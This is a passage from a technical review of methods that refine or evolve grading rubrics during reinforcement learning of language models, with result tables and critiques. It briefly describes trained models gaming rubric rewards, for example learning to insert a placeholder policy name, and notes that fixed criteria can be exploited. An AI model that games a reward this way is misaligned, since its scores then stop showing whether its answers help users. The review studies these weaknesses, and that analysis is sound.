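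Real rubrics break the first two assumptions. A score may depend on length as well as quality, and a rubric with only a few criteria produces many ties, so its scores aren't evenly spread. If every answer in the top tenth received the same score, strong training would bring the win rate to about 0.95 instead of 0.90. The ties would then stop the model from improving further but wouldn't make it worse. The theory is a good reason to improve how rubrics score the best answers, but it doesn't predict how far a particular rubric will fall short.

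### Refining a rubric before training

The starting model rarely writes the answers that matter most, so Zhang and colleagues use answers from stronger models instead. Their method builds on the one-off comparison of candidate answers by repeating it with the best candidates:

1. GPT-4.1 writes a rubric from the prompt alone, with weights from 1 to 3.
2. A judge scores a pool of answers with the current rubric and picks the two highest-scoring ones.
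3. GPT-4.1 reads these two answers and the rubric, identifies what distinguishes the answers, and adds, rewrites, splits or deletes criteria accordingly.
4. The judge scores the pool again with the revised rubric, and the process repeats.

One prompt describes a girl with repeated pain near the inner corner of the eye, chills and double vision. Two answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro diagnose a blood clot in a large vein behind the eyes, and both score 18 out of 20. The revised rubric adds a criterion for recommending urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis, which only the first answer does. It also gives the first answer a point for noting that other nerves may be affected, and the scores become 25 and 22 out of 27. The first answer, as printed in the paper, names only one nerve, so that point looks unearned unless the paper shortened the answer.

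The researchers trained Qwen3-8B-Base with GRPO on rubrics from different stages of this process. GPT-4.1 compared the trained models' answers with those of Qwen3-8B, a more fully trained version of the same model. The "good" answers came from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the "excellent" ones from Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the diverse pool from 16 leading models. PRBench tests professional reasoning using criteria written by experts.

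| Training | Health win rate | HealthBench | Finance win rate | PRBench, finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.8% | 17.2 | 5.8% | 17.4 |
| Imitating excellent answers | 25.8% | 30.0 | 26.0% | 22.2 |
| Rubric from the prompt alone | 21.7% | 30.0 | 37.2% | 26.9 |
| + one good pair | 22.4% | 29.1 | 39.1% | 26.9 |
| + one excellent pair | 26.5% | 31.6 | 42.2% | 28.4 |
| + four excellent pairs | 31.4% | 33.5 | 48.9% | 29.6 |
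| + four excellent, diverse pairs | 34.4% | 35.1 | 49.6% | 30.2 |

Revising the criteria with one pair of good answers barely helped, while using one pair of excellent answers raised the win rate in health by almost 5 points. Three more excellent pairs added another 5 points in health and nearly 7 in finance. Drawing the pairs from several models added 3 points in health and less than 1 in finance, and the finance gain could be noise.

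GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and picked the winners, so training may have taught the model GPT-4.1's preferences. The researchers used GPT-4.1 for both so that disagreements between writer and judge wouldn't affect the comparison. HealthBench is a better check because physicians wrote its criteria, and the refined rubrics still gained 5 points over the prompt-only ones there. In *Rubric Armor* and *Rubrics on Trial*, the method, called ChasingTail, also beat rubrics written in one request.

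The evidence that better ranking of strong answers caused these gains is less convincing. On pairs of answers from the stronger Qwen3-8B, the prompt-only rubrics agreed with GPT-4.1's preference 40.3% of the time, with ties counted as wrong. Four excellent pairs raised this to 49.2%, while four diverse pairs led to the best trained model but raised agreement only to 47.9%. The diverse pairs produced the most accurate rubrics for weaker answers, at 69.8%. Some of the improvement may also come from fewer ties.

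In longer runs, models trained on the prompt-only rubrics, or on rubrics refined with one pair, peaked early and then declined quickly in both win rate and benchmark score. Models trained on the diverse rubrics also began to decline, but much later. Refining a rubric in advance can prepare it for better answers from other models, but it can't cover every habit the target model will develop.

### Adding criteria from current answers

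Rezaei and colleagues' method, Online Rubrics Elicitation, compares the target model's current answers with those of a control model, which is either the starting model or the target model from one step earlier. For each prompt, o3-mini reads eight pairs of answers, lists differences that the existing rubric does not cover, and turns them into weighted criteria. After removing duplicates, the method adds about eight criteria to the human-written rubric for that step. The judge then scores the answers, and the scores are used to update the target model.

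In the paper's example, a user asks how to test for carbon dioxide, and the rubric gives nine points for mentioning that limewater turns milky. Two answers both get full marks. One adds that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide, and the other adds an unnecessary remark about solubility. The researchers call the first addition a desirable quality that the rubric fails to reward, but it is false, because sulphur dioxide also turns limewater milky. A model that writes criteria by comparing answers could easily write one that rewards this mistake.

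The researchers justify the method with a limit on how far an incomplete rubric can misdirect training:

error in the update ≤ S × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₘ|)

The w's are the weights of the missing criteria, and S measures how sensitive the model's answer probabilities are to changes in its parameters. Adding a missing criterion with the right weight lowers the limit. The result assumes every criterion already in the rubric belongs there, so it doesn't cover the harm from adding a false one.

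The table compares fixed human rubrics with three ways of adding to them. In the first, o3-mini sees only one answer at a time.

| Test | Fixed | + criteria from single answers | + comparison with starting model | + comparison with previous step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday prompts, human criteria | 61.0 | 62.9 | 62.7 | 63.2 |
| Everyday prompts, win rate | 62.2 | 64.9 | 67.6 | 68.2 |
| AlpacaEval | 46.4 | 48.1 | 54.0 | 55.0 |
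| AlpacaEval, adjusted for length | 28.0 | 29.4 | 31.5 | 30.4 |
| Science and maths, human criteria | 39.2 | 40.9 | 41.4 | 41.5 |
| Science and maths, win rate | 51.8 | 57.1 | 61.0 | 56.5 |
| GPQA Diamond | 36.2 | 33.6 | 37.6 | 38.1 |

Both kinds of comparison beat the fixed rubrics on every test. Extra criteria based on single answers did almost as well on human criteria, so much of that gain would have come from adding any extra criteria. Comparing answers helped more with win rates. On AlpacaEval, adjusting for length reduces the lead over fixed rubrics from about 8 points to between 2 and 4.

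Ding and colleagues got much worse results when they tried the method on HealthBench. Qwen3-8B trained with it earned 37.7% of the available points on HealthBench Hard, compared with 38.3% when trained with the physicians' fixed rubrics. For Qwen3-4B, the scores were 8.0% and 27.8%, and the 8.0% was far below the model's score before reinforcement learning. These are single runs, and a difference in implementation could matter. Ding and colleagues kept adding criteria to the same list, while Rezaei and colleagues' algorithm starts a new set of additions at every step.

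*DR Tulu* revises each question's rubric during training while limiting its length. Before training, GPT-4.1 uses web search results to write initial criteria for each question, which stay in place throughout. At each training step, GPT-4.1 reads all the target model's answers to a question, along with the material the model found in its searches, and writes new criteria. Positive criteria reward strengths or facts that the rubric misses, and negative ones penalize faults such as copying sources word for word. After scoring, the system deletes any added criterion on which all the answers got the same score. It ranks the other added criteria by how widely the answers' scores differ and keeps only the top few.

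This pruning reduces the amount of judging but has two weaknesses. First, a criterion that every answer meets has no effect on the current update, but it would penalise a later answer that failed it. Once the system has deleted it, the model can fall back into the old fault unnoticed until the writer restores the criterion. The permanent criteria reduce this risk for the faults they cover. Second, ranking criteria by spread does not measure whether they favour the better answers.

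In the experiment with the survey paper, the system added a criterion penalizing irrelevant code, and fewer answers contained code as training continued. Revising the criteria raised the average score across three research benchmarks by up to 2 points over using only the first set, and the gap widened during training. Search seems to do more than revision to make criteria specific. Only 22% of criteria written without search stated what an answer should contain, compared with 56% of the first search-based set and 52% of those added during training.

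The method does not require a strong model to write the rubrics. After 1,000 training steps, the average score on four benchmarks had risen by 5.7 points when GPT-4.1 wrote the rubrics and GPT-4.1-mini judged responses against them. It rose by 4.4 points when Qwen3-8B, the model from which DR Tulu was trained, did both.

### Training the rubric writer and the target model together

EvoRubrics, Ding and colleagues' own method, also trains the rubric writer during the run. The writer and the target model are the same Qwen3 network with separate sets of small add-on weights. For each prompt, one writes four answers and the other writes four rubrics. A judge scores every answer with every rubric, and an answer's reward is its average over the four. The writer's reward has four equal parts:

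- how widely the rubric spreads the answers' scores
- how much its criteria differ from one another
- how closely it resembles the physicians' rubric
- how much the target model's answers improve on the physicians' rubric after it revises them using the generated one.

Half of the reward therefore depends on human-written criteria. The table compares this version with training on the physicians' fixed rubrics.

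| Test | 4B, fixed | 4B, EvoRubrics | 8B, fixed | 8B, EvoRubrics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench Hard | 27.8 | 36.6 | 38.3 | 42.3 |
| Gunjal and colleagues' medical questions | 42.2 | 60.5 | 57.3 | 61.7 |
| MT-Bench (first turn, out of 10) | 6.04 | 7.74 | 7.25 | 7.48 |
| FollowBench (all constraints met) | 32.5 | 53.9 | 58.3 | 63.0 |

EvoRubrics did best in every comparison, though each result is from one run. The physicians' rubrics seem to have kept the writer's criteria useful, since the version without them improved the smaller model only on HealthBench Hard. Every version that left out part or all of the writer's reward scored between 29.1% and 34.5% on HealthBench Hard.

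Some of the generated criteria had the wrong sign. One rubric, for a question about severe throat swelling, deducts 6 points for clear instructions on when to seek emergency care and 7 for listing specific signs such as noisy breathing. The first part of the writer's reward can't discourage this, because a weight of −6 spreads the scores as much as a weight of +6. The other parts should penalise such errors but evidently did not remove them all. Joint training also only slightly improved the rubrics' agreement with human preferences. On RubricBench's difficult pairs, preference accuracy rose from 48.9% to 51.9% for the smaller writer and from 50.0% to 52.4% for the larger.

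Training the larger model for 500 steps took 33.9 hours with fixed rubrics, 42.7 hours (26% more) with Online Rubrics Elicitation and 60.5 hours (78% more) with EvoRubrics. EvoRubrics scores each of four answers against each of four rubrics, which makes 16 combinations per prompt instead of four.

Ties can become more common even when the rubric writer is trained regularly. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric*, trained one Qwen3-8B model as both writer and target, switching roles after a fixed number of steps. On 100 test prompts, all answers tied in 27% to 32% of groups through step 800, and in 44% at step 1,000. The model's average on five other benchmarks rose only from 60.8 to 61.0 between steps 500 and 1,000.

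Their alternative, RACE, first checks whether tied or nearly tied answers differ in wording and meaning. It skips the group if they are too similar, and otherwise saves a pair of the answers for training the writer. It trains the writer only when high, nearly equal scores have become common. RACE did better than fixed switching on all eight tasks in the researchers' tests.

RACE rewards the rubric writer for widening the score gap between a saved pair of answers, and penalises it for reversing the order the old rubric gave. But the old rubric gave the two answers nearly equal scores, so their order may be accidental. If the scores were exactly equal, a fixed tie-breaking rule decides which answer counts as better, and the writer earns its reward by agreeing with that rule.

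### Changing the prompt as well

Criteria can't fairly separate two answers that are equally good, so *LLM-as-a-Tutor* (Kim, Ho et al., 2026) makes the task harder when this happens. Before each pass through the training data, a tutor model compares two of the target model's answers to each prompt. If it can't tell which is better, it adds a requirement to the prompt and matching criteria to the rubric. Otherwise, it leaves the prompt and rubric unchanged.

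The researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B with Qwen3-8B as tutor and judge. The table shows average scores over five measures of instruction following.

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 49.1 |
| Fixed prompts and rubrics | 50.5 |
| Fixed prompts, new criteria for current weaknesses | 51.0 |
| Harder prompts where answers were indistinguishable | 52.0 |

The differences are small, but the order of the last three was the same with a second evaluation judge. Choosing which prompts to add requirements to also mattered. On a narrower set of three measures, the method averaged 43.2, compared with 42.8 when the tutor added requirements to randomly chosen prompts and 42.1 when it added them to every prompt. Over three passes, the method added an average of 0.83 requirements per prompt.

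Adding a requirement can make scores differ without distinguishing good answers from bad ones. One prompt asks for a friendly email reminding an employee that company policy requires a doctor's note for longer absences. All the answers scored 100, so the tutor added a requirement that the email give the policy's name, which the user never supplied. An answer that inserted the placeholder "[Company Policy Name]" still scored 100, while one that told the employee to consult a supervisor scored 60. With these scores as rewards, the model learns to insert a placeholder.

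### Introducing criteria one at a time

In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) write all the criteria before training, then start with one and add another every 100 steps. The newest gets half the weight, and the older ones share the rest equally, so with three criteria the weights are ½, ¼ and ¼. For each active criterion, a frozen copy of the starting model compares every pair of answers, and an answer's reward is its weighted share of wins.

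They chose 100 steps after training separate models, each on a single criterion for fiction, such as plot coherence. Each model kept improving on its criterion for 200 steps, but the overall quality of its stories peaked near step 100 and then fell.

With the full method, Qwen3-4B kept improving past 1,000 steps and won 73.9% of comparisons with the starting model on FictionBench, a test of short fiction. A model trained on the whole rubric at once, with ordinary scores, won 57.5%. Most of this advantage seems to come from comparing answers in pairs. A model trained with pairwise judging on the whole rubric at once won 69.6%, while one trained with ordinary scores and criteria introduced gradually won 55.7%.

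Three professional annotators also compared 500 pairs of stories each and preferred the trained model's story 70.5% of the time. This is rare human evidence that training on rubrics improves answers. But the annotators compared the trained model only with the model before training, so the result doesn't show that introducing criteria gradually is better than using them all from the start.

On HealthBench, introducing criteria gradually seems to matter more. The researchers wrote 13 general criteria based on the benchmark's rubrics and added one every 50 steps. The table shows the improvement over the starting model, including on a subset whose criteria several physicians validated.

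| Training | Full HealthBench | Validated subset |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rubric | +8.3% | +7.5% |
| Separate rubric for each prompt | +13.5% | +10.5% |
| Gradual introduction, ordinary scores | +13.4% | +23.9% |
| Gradual introduction, pairwise comparisons | +14.6% | +25.4% |

Pairwise judging takes a lot of compute. Eight answers make 28 pairs, so judging them on 13 criteria requires 364 comparisons per prompt. Motwani and colleagues suggest running tournaments instead of comparing every pair. The method also relies on people to write the criteria, though the same schedule could work with generated ones.

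### Whether criteria must keep changing

Revising a rubric during training may help because the criteria get better, or because they change along with the model. If better criteria are enough, a developer could revise the rubric during a trial run and then train a fresh copy of the model on the final version.

*AMARIS* (2026) tested revising rubrics for individual prompts during training. Continual revision scored 1.7 to 2.3 points higher on four benchmarks than keeping the original rubrics fixed. It scored only 0.1 to 0.4 points higher than training on the final rubrics from the start, so most of the benefit came from better criteria rather than from changing them as the model improved.

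Fan and Yoon, by contrast, found that changing the rubric throughout training worked better than using the final rubric from the start. On HealthBench Hard, their model scored 8.83 with the original rubric, 9.04 with the final one and 13.02 with the changing one. On dental X-rays, the scores were 20.59, 21.78 and 26.35 in the same order. Fan and Yoon suggest that a requirement aimed at errors that appear late in training gives a different training signal when it is introduced too early. Nobody has tested both studies' methods with the same model and data, so it is unclear why their results differ.

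*RARE* compared old and revised rubrics at three checkpoints by training one copy of the model further on the old rubric and another on the revised one, then scoring both with fixed measures. The copies trained on the revised rubric led by an average of 0.12 points after 5 steps and 0.79 after 20. This shows a benefit from one revision, but the new criteria might have helped just as much if they had been used from the beginning.

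Changing the criteria also makes training scores hard to interpret. In *DRACO*, the two runs with changing rubrics averaged 66.9% and 74.2%, compared with about 95% for the two with fixed rubrics. The rubric writer had instructions to look for criteria that at least one answer would probably fail, so the lower scores did not mean worse answers. Answers from one of the changing-rubric runs scored 91.3% when the researchers rescored them with the fixed rubrics, which that run had never used.

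Chen, Han and colleagues propose keeping broad criteria such as factual accuracy and safety fixed while detailed ones change. Scores on the fixed criteria would remain comparable, but the model could still learn to exploit them because they stay in the reward for the whole run. To choose between checkpoints, a developer also needs a test that is not used in training. In *DR Tulu*, higher training scores usually went with better benchmark results within a run, but the runs with the highest training scores did not always do best on the benchmarks.
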